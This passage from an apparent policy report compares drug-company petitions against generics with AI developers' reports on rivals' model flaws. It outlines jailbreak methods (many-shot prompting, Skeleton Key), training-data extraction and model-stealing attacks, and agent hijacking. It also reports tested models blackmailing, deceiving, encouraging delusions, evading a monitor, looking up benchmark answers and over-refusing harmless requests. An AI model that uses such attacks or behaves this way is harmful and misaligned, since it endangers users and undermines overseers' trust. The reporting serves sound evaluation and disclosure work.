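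On April 9, 2012, the FDA rejected ViroPharma's arguments and approved three generic versions of Vancocin. It called the petition "unsupported", according to FDLI's *FTC v. Shire ViroPharma* (2020). ViroPharma lost 70% of its Vancocin sales within a few months. If generics would have taken the same share a year earlier, each month of delay in 2011 protected about $17.5 million in sales. The FTC put the total gain from the delay at hundreds of millions of dollars.

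ViroPharma also wanted the FDA to require competitors to run patient trials, although the agency had approved Vancocin capsules in 1986 on the basis of laboratory tests, without such trials.

Shire (2017), which had bought ViroPharma in 2014, replied that the case was "wholly without merit" and that it had played no part in the petitions. No court decided who was right. The FTC sued in February 2017 under section 13(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it go directly to a federal court if it has reason to believe a company "is violating, or is about to violate" the law. ViroPharma had made its last filing almost five years earlier. The FTC argued that a past violation was enough if the company was reasonably likely to repeat it, and that ViroPharma still sold other brand-name drugs and had the same incentive to protect them. The trial judge dismissed the case in March 2018 because the complaint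 gave no facts suggesting that ViroPharma was about to violate the law.

An appeals court agreed in February 2019. CA3blog's *New opinion — FTC's suit against drug maker was filed too late* quotes the court's warning that suing over long-past petitions could discourage people from lawfully petitioning the government. The FTC could have used its own slower administrative process instead. In 2021 the Supreme Court narrowed section 13(b) further, ruling in a different case that the FTC can't use it to recover money. Even if the FTC sued promptly under that section, it could now only stop the petitions, and the company could keep the money it had already made from the delay.

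### What Congress tried in 2007

Congress changed the rules in 2007, during ViroPharma's campaign. Under the new law, the FDA may not delay a generic because of a petition unless it decides a delay is necessary to protect public health. The law gave the FDA 180 days to answer a petition, and Congress cut this to 150 in 2012. A petitioner must certify that it did not delay filing. The FDA can reject a petition at once if the petition's primary purpose is delay and it does not on its face raise a valid scientific or regulatory issue.

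At first the law didn't reduce the number of petitions. Carrier and Wander found that average annual filings rose from 27 to 34, and petitions by brand-name companies against generics from 9 to 16. The FDA counted only six petitions up to 2015 that had delayed generics, affecting eight drugs for between 9 and 138 days, although Carrier and Minniti regard its definition of delay as narrow. Carrier and Minniti also found that the FDA had never used its power to reject a petition at once. The conditions for using it are probably too strict, since a company with good lawyers and scientists can usually find one respectable question to include.

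The FDA says it has met the deadline partly by taking staff off other work. It also says the law requires it to put these petitions ahead of others that may raise important safety concerns. As a result, a company trying to delay a competitor can get an answer sooner than a doctor warning about a drug already on sale.

In September 2019 the FDA published guidance on how it would recognise a petition meant to delay, and said it would refer such petitions to the FTC and name them in its reports to Congress. It received only four 505(q) petitions in fiscal 2023, found that none was primarily meant to delay, and reported no delays to any of the 782 generics it approved that year. The FDA thinks the guidance may have helped, and the dates fit fairly well. The agency resolved 21 petitions in fiscal 2018, 8 in fiscal 2019 (which began as it published a draft of the guidance), 13 in 2020 and no more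 than 7 in any year since. But nobody has ruled out other causes, such as changes in which drugs were about to lose protection.

Some senators want stronger penalties and introduced the Stop STALLING Act in March 2025, which would let the FTC seek fines for baseless petitions against generics. The bill would also presume that a petition is part of a sham series if the health department has referred it as an attempt to delay. PolicySoup's *S. 1095 (119th) Bill Overview* lists the bill as on the Senate's calendar.

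### The law on reporting a competitor's AI model

The appeals court's warning reflects the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, under which companies are generally immune from antitrust claims over what they ask the government to do. The doctrine would also protect an AI developer. It is named after two Supreme Court cases from the 1960s. In the first, railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies. The Supreme Court held that antitrust law didn't forbid this, even if the railroads meant to harm their competitors.

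The immunity doesn't cover a "sham", where a company uses the petitioning process to hurt a competitor and doesn't care about the outcome. The judge in the ViroPharma case explained that courts use two tests. For a single petition, they first ask whether it was objectively baseless, and consider the company's motive only if it was. For a series, they ask whether the company filed without regard to merit and to harm a competitor through the process itself. The FTC said ViroPharma had filed a series, but ViroPharma said it had really made one petition. The judge left that question for a trial that never took place, but he refused to dismiss the case on grounds of immunity.

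An AI developer that asks officials to act on a flaw in a competitor's model would probably get the same protection. This could cover Amazon's contacts with US officials over Claude Fable 5, depending on what Amazon asked for. If the flaw is real and the request is reasonable, the report isn't baseless, so the developer's motive is legally irrelevant. A developer would be at more risk if it sent a stream of reports without caring whether they were right. The doctrine does not excuse lying, and it is a crime to knowingly tell federal officials something false that is important to their decision. The doctrine also does not cover what competitors tell each other, which antitrust law limits separately.

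Public claims about a competitor are easier to challenge. The Lanham Act, the main federal law on false advertising, lets a company sue a competitor for false or misleading statements of fact about the company's products in advertising or promotion, if the statements are specific enough to check. In 2023 an appeals court allowed the security company Enigma Software to pursue a claim against Malwarebytes, whose software had labelled Enigma's programs "malicious" and a "threat". The court treated those labels as claims of fact, partly because Malwarebytes was in the same business as Enigma.

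An advertisement that wrongly says a competitor's model will help anyone build a weapon could lead to a similar suit. A literally true claim can also break the law if it misleads, such as by implying that only the competitor's model fails a test that every model fails. In that case, the company suing usually needs evidence that customers were deceived. Epic would have had trouble suing Google on this basis over the Fortnite publicity, because the flaw was real and Google was talking to reporters rather than advertising.

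### Where the comparison with AI fails

Checking a jailbreak is much quicker than settling a dispute about bioequivalence. A competent tester with the prompts and access to the model can often reproduce a jailbreak within hours. An agency would therefore have little excuse for leaving a competitor's report open for months, let alone the six years that ViroPharma's campaign lasted. Judging severity takes longer, because the tester has to find out what the jailbreak lets attackers do that their existing tools don't.

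Another difference is that a brand-name drug company gains whenever the FDA does nothing, because a generic can't be sold until the agency approves it. An AI model that is already on sale stays on sale while officials consider a report, so the competitor that filed the report gains only if officials act or the news gets out. But if officials suspend the model before checking the report, its developer is in the same position as a generic company waiting for approval. A few weeks off the market could hurt the developer more than the generic company, because competitors release new AI models so often.

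The brand-name company can also expect to keep most of the sales that a generic would have taken. An AI developer has several competitors, so customers who leave one of them may not choose the company that reported the flaw.

Finally, the kind of evidence used to expose the drug companies would be less useful for judging AI developers' motives. Carrier and his colleagues could count petitions because the FDA posts them and its responses on a public docket, but a developer can report a jailbreak to officials privately. Even a complete record of these reports would be hard to interpret. The main reason to suspect the drug companies' motives is that the FDA rejected most petitions against generics, whereas a developer's jailbreak reports could all be accurate whatever its motive.

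## AI developers testing one another's models, 2023 to 2025

Outsiders rarely learn what an AI developer has told officials about a competitor's model. They know more about what developers told each other in 2023 and 2024, because some researchers who found flaws then published papers. These papers usually include a short statement of whom the team warned and when.

### Training data from ChatGPT

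Language models memorise some of their training text, which may include private information or copyrighted books, and developers train chatbots not to recite it. In 2023 researchers from Google DeepMind and five universities found a type of prompt that made ChatGPT drop its conversational style and produce raw text, some of it memorised. They recovered more than 10,000 passages of training data for about $200, including a real email address and phone number, and estimated that a larger budget would yield over ten times as many passages (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*).

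One of the researchers noticed the odd behaviour on July 11, while working on something else, and by July 31 the team knew that ChatGPT was reciting its training data. They sent OpenAI a draft on August 30 and published on November 28, after 90 days, the same period that Project Zero allows for software flaws. A much longer embargo would have been risky, since other people had noticed the same behaviour in early August, though they didn't realise the text was training data.

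OpenAI issued a patch, according to SC Media's *What can you get for $200?*. The researchers warned that a company can easily block one prompt, but that the model will still have memorised the text. The conference version of their work, published two years later as *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), describes two attacks instead of one.

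The team also sent drafts to the makers of the open models it had studied. It said the ChatGPT attack did not, as far as it knew, work on any other commercial model it had tested. The team did not name those models in its disclosure statement, so the statement doesn't show whether they included Google's.

That claim concerned only one attack, not memorisation in general. In August and September 2025, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried a different method on four companies' models, which they describe in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026). Without a jailbreak, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 76.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word, and xAI's Grok 3 reproduced 70.3%. With a jailbreak, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reproduced 95.8% and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 only 4%. The settings differed between models, and Ahmed and colleagues warn against using the figures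 to rank the companies. But the results show why a developer can't declare its own model free of a flaw just because one attack failed.

Ahmed and colleagues, of Stanford and Yale, told all four companies on September 9, 2025, and also waited 90 days. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. When the 90 days ended, the method still worked on some of the systems.

### The hidden size of OpenAI's models

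Google DeepMind's next report was more sensitive because the flaw exposed information about model size, which developers usually keep as a trade secret. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) showed that a paying customer could work out a model's width, one measure of its size, from the model's answers.

The attack measures a model's width from its outputs. Before producing each piece of text, a model reduces its calculations to a list of numbers, perhaps a few thousand long, and the length of this list is the width. The final layer turns the list into a score for every possible next piece, of which there may be 100,000. Because each set of scores is computed from a much shorter list, the sets can't all vary independently. Someone who collects enough sets can count how many are independent, and that count is the width. With more queries, the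 same approach recovers the final layer itself, apart from some ambiguity that no amount of data can remove.

The team recovered the whole final layer of two older OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. It also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models then behind ChatGPT.

Google's researchers got OpenAI's permission before attacking its models, though they could have learned its secrets without telling anyone. They asked OpenAI to confirm the results and deleted the data. At OpenAI's request, they left the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo out of the paper. One of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI by then.

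According to a blog post also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), in December 2023 the team notified every service it knew to be vulnerable, as well as several that weren't, in case a variant of the attack worked on them. Google changed its service after 90 days, and OpenAI followed on March 3, 2024. Both restricted a combination of settings that had made the attack cheap, so the attack became more expensive but remained possible. Anthropic had never offered one of those settings, so its models were not vulnerable.

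The paper's first lines name Google's own PaLM-2 alongside ChatGPT as vulnerable. However, the paper, written largely by Google employees, reports measurements of OpenAI's models and none of Google's, because OpenAI's were the only commercial models the team had permission to attack. Carlini and colleagues thanked OpenAI for that permission. The company that cooperated most therefore had the most published about it, which might lead other companies to refuse permission.

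A separate team found the same flaw at about the same time, which offers some support for CERT/CC's warning that more than one person can find the same flaw.

### Two jailbreaks that worked on many models

In April 2024 Anthropic published a jailbreak that worked on its own models and on its competitors'. The attacker fills a very long prompt with invented examples of an assistant answering harmful questions, and the model tends to continue the pattern. In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude 2.0, but also tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Meta's Llama 2 and a model from the French company Mistral. On a set of questions meant to bring out malevolent personality traits, about 128 examples were enough to make all five models give the harmful answers. They left out Google's models because Google didn't provide the output probabilities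 the comparison needed.

Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), which made the attack public, explains that the company had confidentially briefed other developers beforehand. It doesn't say how long the embargo lasted or whether any other developer had a fix ready. Anthropic had found that retraining a model to resist the attack only increased the number of examples an attacker needed. Screening and altering prompts before they reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

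Anthropic gave several reasons for publishing, including that the attack was so simple that others would probably find it soon, and that models were not yet capable enough for a jailbreak to cause a catastrophe. The second reason is weaker now than it was in 2024. Anthropic used its own model as the main example of failure, so the notice seems a poor way to take customers from a competitor, though it could still have been good publicity for a company that sells itself on safety.

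A few months later, Microsoft published a jailbreak that gets a model to add a warning to forbidden material instead of refusing to produce it. Microsoft's *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique* lists seven models on which the jailbreak worked in April and May 2024: two from OpenAI and one each from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and Cohere. Microsoft reported that all seven complied fully with requests on subjects that included explosives and bioweapons. GPT-4, which was not one of the seven, mostly resisted because it gave less weight to rules in a user's message than to those set by the application's developer.

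Microsoft told the affected companies before it published the notice but, like Anthropic, didn't say how far in advance. It had already mentioned the technique briefly, under the name "Master Key", in a talk at its developer conference. It added protection to its Copilot assistants and to the models it hosted for customers on Azure, its cloud service.

Microsoft's commercial interest here differed from the one in the browser disputes. It rented out other companies' models through Azure, so it had little reason to frighten customers away from them, but it did have a reason to sell protection. In the notice, Microsoft recommends its own filters and security products at length. The advice is sensible, since filters outside a model can stop attacks that the model's training doesn't. But the notice reports failures only in seven models from other companies and doesn't indicate how a model built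 by Microsoft would have done.

### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other

In all four cases, whoever found the flaw chose the test, and the other companies heard about it afterwards or shortly before it was run on their models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tried a more equal arrangement, in which each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They published the results on August 27.

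OpenAI and Anthropic tested models that were already on sale, using the standard paid interface for software developers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and both Claude models can reason at length before answering. To let the tests run, each company relaxed some of the external safety filters around its own models. The results therefore describe the models themselves, and people using ChatGPT or the Claude app might have had extra protection.

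Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, give Anthropic's results, and OpenAI (2025) gives its own in a parallel report. The main ones were:

| Tester | Test | Result | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping simulated users to do harm | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped, while o3 and Sonnet 4 were the most careful | Some outer filters were off |
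| Anthropic | Refusing harmless requests | o3 in about 4% of conversations, Sonnet 4 in under 1% | The scenarios were extreme |
| Anthropic | Blackmail in an invented workplace | o3 in 9% of runs, o4-mini in 1% | Anthropic changed the test for these two models |
| OpenAI | Keeping a password secret | Perfect scores for o3, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 | A harder version did separate the models |
| OpenAI | Answering factual questions without web access | The Claude models refused up to 70%, while o3 answered far more and made more errors | The models normally have web access |
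| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | o3 and o4-mini scored slightly above the Claude models | Grading errors explained most of the gap |
| OpenAI | Deceiving people in 13 stressful scenarios | o3 and Sonnet 4 did so least | OpenAI built most scenarios to catch its own smaller models |

The most worrying results concerned misuse. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 gave detailed help to simulated users who wanted to make drugs or bombs or plan terrorist attacks, usually after a plain request. In one case, GPT-4.1 advised a cautious 68-year-old widow to put her savings into risky products that would roughly triple her adviser's fees. Claude Opus 4 did some of the same things, though it generally took more persuading.

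Each company also reported weaknesses in its own models. Anthropic found that Opus 4, like GPT-4.1, was especially prone to encouraging simulated users who seemed to be having delusions. Opus 4 was also slightly more likely than the other models to report a user's apparent wrongdoing to outsiders without being told to. The Claude models were better than OpenAI's at completing a harmful task without a monitoring system detecting it, but Anthropic attributed most of that difference to its test setup, which made the OpenAI models less capable. OpenAI acknowledged that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were clearly easier to jailbreak than the reasoning models, and that o3 and o4-mini made up more facts about real people than the Claude models did.

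Neither company wanted readers to treat the results as a ranking. Anthropic had built its tools for Claude, and its main test required OpenAI's models to operate software by writing commands as plain text, an unfamiliar format for them. GPT-4o and o3 made clear mistakes with these commands in about 6% of conversations. A Claude model graded the conversations, although it generally couldn't see which model had produced them. Anthropic also left out o3-pro, OpenAI's strongest reasoning model, because the tools didn't support it. OpenAI's automatic grader wrongly marked many polite refusals from Claude as successful jailbreaks. OpenAI discovered these errors by reading the answers, but a less scrupulous competitor could have published the raw scores.

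Some of the bias favored the competitor's models. OpenAI had developed many of its prompts by looking for weak spots in its own models, and Anthropic had designed its blackmail scenarios around faults it already knew in Claude. Such tests tend to miss a competitor's weak spots, which may be elsewhere.

The press drew comparisons anyway. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported the next day that o3 had behaved most robustly and that three other OpenAI models were more willing to help with abuse. The damage to OpenAI was limited because it had already launched GPT-5 in early August and could say that the new model had improved on many of the problems. Anthropic likewise pointed to Opus 4.1, which it had tested after the exercise ended.

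Anthropic and OpenAI exchanged results before publication to avoid misunderstandings. This is a strong safeguard against unfair attacks, but it also gives the developer of a flawed model a chance to soften the published findings. Nothing in the two reports suggests that this happened, and Anthropic's account of GPT-4.1 is critical.

It is less clear how much the exercise improved safety. OpenAI said Anthropic's findings mostly matched problems it already knew about and was working on. Anthropic said it had learned about limitations in its own models, and that testing unfamiliar models had exposed faults in its tests. Exposing those faults may be the larger benefit, since a company that tests only its own models can easily attribute a quirk of the test to the model.

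Anthropic expected closely coordinated exercises to remain a small part of its testing, because they took a lot of organising and needed people who knew the other company's models well. It thought publishing its tests for anyone to run would reach more developers. OpenAI was keener on further rounds and thought shared tools would make them easier. It saw a role in such testing for independent testers such as AISI and its American counterpart, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

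### Who may test a competitor's model

Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude after the tests but before the results were published. Crouse (2025) reported in *Claude API Controversy* that Anthropic announced this on August 1, 2025, after finding that OpenAI's engineers had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in work on the forthcoming GPT-5. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to reverse engineer its models or use them to build competing products. The Decoder, citing WIRED, reported that OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and compared it with its own models on programming, creative writing, and responses to prompts about child sexual abuse, self-harm and defamation.

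OpenAI replied that testing other companies' models was standard industry practice and helped improve safety. In a statement quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Revokes OpenAI's Access To Claude Over Terms of Service Violation*, it called the decision disappointing, given that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's models. Anthropic said it would keep giving OpenAI access for benchmarking and safety evaluations.

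That promise depends on distinguishing safety testing from product development, but the same test often serves both purposes. If OpenAI finds that Claude handles a question about self-harm better than its own model does, it can retrain its model to match, which makes its users safer and its product more competitive. Under this arrangement, Anthropic decides how to classify each use of Claude. It can reasonably object to a competitor using Claude to write code for GPT-5, but a test of how Claude responds to dangerous prompts is much harder to classify.

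An AI developer that runs its model on its own servers can quickly close a competitor's account. Makers of ordinary software have less control; Microsoft couldn't take back the copies of Windows that Google's Project Zero researchers were examining. A competitor that finds an embarrassing flaw in an AI model therefore has to consider whether publishing it could mean losing access. If it found the flaw while breaking the terms of service, it also has a reason to be vague about its methods, which makes the flaw harder for anyone else to check.

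Nothing suggests that Anthropic acted because of what OpenAI's safety tests found. It gave a commercial reason, and the two companies published their joint results less than four weeks later. Still, the exercise had depended on each company's goodwill, including its willingness to relax its own filters. Neither had a right to keep testing the other's models if they had a serious dispute.

### The criticism of Grok 4

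OpenAI and Anthropic researchers treated xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, differently in the summer of 2025. On July 8, xAI's chatbot Grok posted antisemitic messages on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), xAI traced the posts to a few lines in Grok's instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". The same week, xAI released a new model, Grok 4, without the safety report that developers usually publish with a major model.

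Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, publicly criticised xAI, writing that he had been reluctant to comment because he worked at a competitor, "but it's not about competition" (quoted in Al-Sibai, *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*). Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless" and a break with the industry's best practices (Fortune, 2025).

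There is a good case that this was a fair warning. Anyone could check whether xAI had published a safety report, so readers didn't have to trust a competitor's word. The criticism gave attackers nothing they could use, and an embargo would have been pointless because xAI already knew what it had and hadn't published. Barak was open about where he worked. Both men were commenting days after a very public failure. An outside tester tried Grok 4 on July 10 and 11 and concluded in *xAI’s Grok 4 has no meaningful safety guardrails* (2025) that its protections were minimal and that filters added by July 15 did not stop his methods.

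The argument that the criticism was selective rests mainly on the conduct of the critics' own employers. OpenAI had released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a safety report, saying it wasn't a frontier model. In tests that summer, Anthropic found GPT-4.1 to be one of the two models most willing to help with serious harm, but it had not yet published the results. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, had also just found that no major AI company was dealing adequately with the dangers of its models, though it credited OpenAI and Anthropic with becoming more transparent. A demand for safety reports also suits companies that already write them, because they can meet it with little extra work and it slows down newer competitors.

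The complaint about Grok 4 was sound, and the comparison with GPT-4.1 doesn't excuse xAI. xAI was presenting Grok 4 as one of the best models in the world, so it needed a safety report more than GPT-4.1, which was a modest update. But the comparison weakens the claim that xAI had broken a rule everyone else followed. Barak and Marks were speaking as individuals, and it would be unfair to treat a researcher's post as a company's campaign. Their employers still benefited from the criticism, and xAI didn't get to see it in advance, as OpenAI and Anthropic would soon allow each other to do.

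## American developers' safety claims about Chinese competitors

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who criticised xAI wanted it to publish a safety report. When the two companies have warned about Chinese competitors, they have asked for more, including tighter limits on chip exports from the US government.

Most of the early warnings concerned DeepSeek, a startup in Hangzhou. In January 2025 it released R1, a reasoning model that seemed close to the best American ones and was reportedly much cheaper to train. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025), reports that the chip maker Nvidia then suffered the biggest one-day loss of any company in US stock market history. R1 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it, modify it and run it on their own computers. Because DeepSeek can't repair copies that people have already downloaded, reporting a flaw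 privately and delaying publication would protect R1's users less than it would protect ChatGPT's.

### A bioweapons test without published results

In an interview published in *ChinaTalk* on February 5, 2025, Schneider (2025) asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether he had anything to say to DeepSeek. Amodei replied that Anthropic tests whether models can produce information about bioweapons that is hard to find on Google or in textbooks. He said DeepSeek's model had done worse than basically any other model Anthropic had tested, with "absolutely no blocks whatsoever".

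Amodei didn't name the model, describe the questions or give any scores. TechCrunch asked both companies for comment and neither replied, according to All Global News' *Anthropic CEO Criticizes DeepSeek's Bioweapons Data Safety Test Performance*. Anthropic had a good reason to keep the questions secret, since they might help someone build a weapon. It could still have published the model's name and the share of questions each company's model refused.

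It is also unclear what the result measured. Amodei described a test of what a model knows, but the result he gave was about whether it refuses to answer. A model that knows only what is in textbooks adds little danger, even if it never refuses. In the same answer, Amodei said he didn't think current models were "literally dangerous in this way", but that they might be within a year or so.

Earlier in the interview, Amodei had called for a ban on selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip that export rules still allowed. His case for export controls rested on military and economic power, and on giving American companies time to make their own models safe. He offered the test result as advice to DeepSeek's engineers, and said he would be happy for them to copy Anthropic's safety methods. Schneider's transcript therefore doesn't really support the conclusion that he brought up the test to win the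 argument about chips. But he also described DeepSeek as a new competitor, and nobody outside Anthropic could check what he said about its product.

### OpenAI's submission to the White House

OpenAI made its claims five weeks later in a formal proposal to the White House, which had invited submissions for a national AI plan. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), called DeepSeek "state-subsidized, state-controlled, and freely available". He warned that the Chinese government could force DeepSeek to manipulate its models to cause harm, and said the models were more willing to explain how to commit crimes such as identity fraud and intellectual property theft.

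Only the claim about crimes concerned a flaw that anyone had measured. OpenAI supported it with a link to a test by Cisco, which sells networking and security products. Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania had randomly chosen 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public collection, and used an automatic method to look for a jailbreak for each one. The method succeeded on R1 for all 50 requests, at a total cost of less than $50. Cisco also had a commercial interest, since the method resembled one in its AI security product and its post recommended that companies buy extra protection. But the requests and the model were public, so a competent outsider could have run a similar test.

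Cisco had also tested American models, but OpenAI left those results out. SecurityWeek reported that the attack worked on OpenAI's o1-preview 26% of the time and on the remaining models between 36% and 96% of the time. The 96% was for Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta, according to TechRadar's *DeepSeek ‘incredibly vulnerable’ to attacks, research claims*. A reader pointed out under Cisco's post that OpenAI's GPT-4o hadn't done much better than R1.

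OpenAI added a political explanation, saying that DeepSeek's answers reflected the Chinese Communist Party's attitude to American intellectual property. Cisco offered a technical one, suggesting that DeepSeek's cheap training methods might have damaged the model's safeguards. Both explanations look unnecessary given Llama's score, because an American company had released a model with almost the same weakness. DeepSeek may simply have put little work into safeguards.

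The label "state-controlled" is also doubtful. Meinhardt and colleagues describe DeepSeek as an offshoot of a private hedge fund that seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support. They found no verified evidence of deliberate backdoors in advanced AI systems. But they share OpenAI's concern about privacy, because DeepSeek's app may send users' data to China, where the government could access it. That risk is much smaller for people who run the model locally.

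OpenAI suggested that countries wanting the best access to American chips might have to ban Chinese models that "violate user privacy and create security risks" from their data centres. It also asked for protection from state AI laws and the freedom to train on copyrighted material. Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan* observes that OpenAI and Meta were both using DeepSeek to justify policies they had lobbied for before DeepSeek became well known. OpenAI's most useful proposal was that the government evaluate foreign models itself, since this would at least mean the models' competitors were no longer doing it.

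### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

In its AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, the administration told CAISI to do this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the part of the Commerce Department that houses CAISI, published the results on September 30 in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. CAISI compared three DeepSeek models, R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some it had built with universities and other agencies.

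Two of the security results stood out:

- **Jailbreaks.** With a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94% of overtly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- **Agent hijacking.** This is prompt injection against an agent, a model that can use software on someone's behalf. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's hidden instructions as agents built on leading American models. In a simulated office, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on login details.

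R1-0528 was the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. CAISI also found that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones.

CAISI's evaluation is far better evidence than Amodei's remark or OpenAI's letter. CAISI named the models and tested American ones too, and anyone can download DeepSeek's models and try public jailbreaks on them. The gap between 94% and 8% is also too large to result from small choices in the test design. Even so, people have misreported the numbers. The otherwise careful Stanford brief, for example, wrongly applies the "12 times" figure to jailbreaks.

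In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called the evaluation "a political hit piece". He makes models with their safeguards removed, so he has an interest in the matter, but some of his objections are good. Outsiders can't check the results by repeating tests on private benchmarks, though keeping the benchmarks private does help stop developers from training their models on the answers. He also argued that CAISI blurred the difference between DeepSeek's app, which sends data to China, and a downloaded model, which can run without sending data anywhere.

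Hartford's best objection is that CAISI didn't compare DeepSeek with Llama or Mistral. Open-weight models like these tend to have weaker protection than models that run only on a developer's servers. He overlooked gpt-oss, the one open-weight American model that CAISI did include. Given how badly Llama did in Cisco's test, including more open models might have made DeepSeek look less unusual.

DeepSeek had published its own assessment two weeks earlier, in a paper on R1 in *Nature*. The company acknowledged that jailbreaks could make R1 produce dangerous material. It rated the model's built-in safety as moderate, about level with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, and said R1 was much safer with the filters on DeepSeek's own service, which people who download the model don't get.

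### The interests of a government evaluator

CAISI doesn't sell models, but it is part of the Commerce Department, which exists partly to help American companies sell theirs. In the announcement of CAISI's DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called it an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and said that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI's tasks include assessing international competition. The evaluation covered price and popularity as well as security, and reported that one American model did similar work for 35% less. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies that model as GPT-5 mini. The price comparison is useful to companies choosing a supplier, but it has nothing to do with safety.

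The US government has a real security interest in accurate results, which it needs to protect American companies from hijacked software. It also benefits if the rest of the world builds on American models, so it has a reason to be selective about which countries' models it examines and which results it publicizes most, even if it makes every measurement honestly. The White House can also restrain CAISI. It did so in June 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026).

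CAISI's record since 2025 is reassuring on this point. It also tests American models, including the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5, and has published results that embarrass American companies. In the transcripts of one hacking benchmark, it found that OpenAI's GPT-5 had looked up answers online three times and o3 once, while DeepSeek's models had not done so at all. CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek's new V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, which reversed its earlier finding on price. It had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop those that favored DeepSeek.

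### What later tests found

CAISI published four more evaluations of Chinese models by the end of July 2026, the last of them with Britain's AISI:

| Published | Model and developer | Ability | Safeguards and security |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot) | Slightly better than DeepSeek V3.1 | No jailbreak or hijacking results |
| May 2026 | V4 Pro (DeepSeek) | About 8 months behind the best US models | No jailbreak or hijacking results |
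| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai) | Similar to GPT-5.2, then about six months old | Mixed |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (Moonshot) | Well below the best US models at hacking | Did not prevent hacking tasks |

Without security results for V4 Pro, it was unclear whether DeepSeek's safeguards had improved. FAR.AI, the nonprofit behind the security leaderboard, then tested the model in its *Security Stress Test*. Attackers with little skill got past V4 Pro's safeguards 98% to 100% of the time in every area tested, including cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. A public jailbreak written for the previous model worked without changes. These results support the earlier finding that DeepSeek's safeguards are weak, and they come from an organisation that is not backed by a government ministry.

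The claim doesn't fully apply to other Chinese developers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of the public hijacking attacks worked on GLM-5.2. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI asked it to do the practical work of building an attack and the request had no obviously malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The biology test measured how often and in how much detail a model answered, but not whether the answers were correct, so it leaves the same uncertainty as Amodei's test.

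The GLM-5.2 assessment also describes the test conditions, which favored the American models. CAISI tested the American models with their developers' outer filters on, as the public gets them, but downloaded the Chinese models and ran them without adding filters. It acknowledged that tests of the Chinese companies' own services might give different results. These test conditions are right for a company deciding whether to run GLM-5.2 on its own machines, but the results are a poor measure of how much care Z.ai takes with customers who use its service. CAISI pointed out that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its safeguards, so even good scores on these tests give limited assurance of safety.

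The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting the attack. The testers had switched off the American models' outer filters to measure their full ability, so this comparison can't show which country's safeguards were better.

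American models also have weaknesses, as FAR.AI showed by cheaply jailbreaking Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Conley and Chang (2026) of Cisco found in *Proprietary Problems* that closed models also fail under repeated pressure. They warned against basing security decisions on a single success rate from single-message attacks, because the models ranked differently in longer conversations. This is a reason to be careful with rankings like the one OpenAI had relied on a year earlier.

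### The copying accusations

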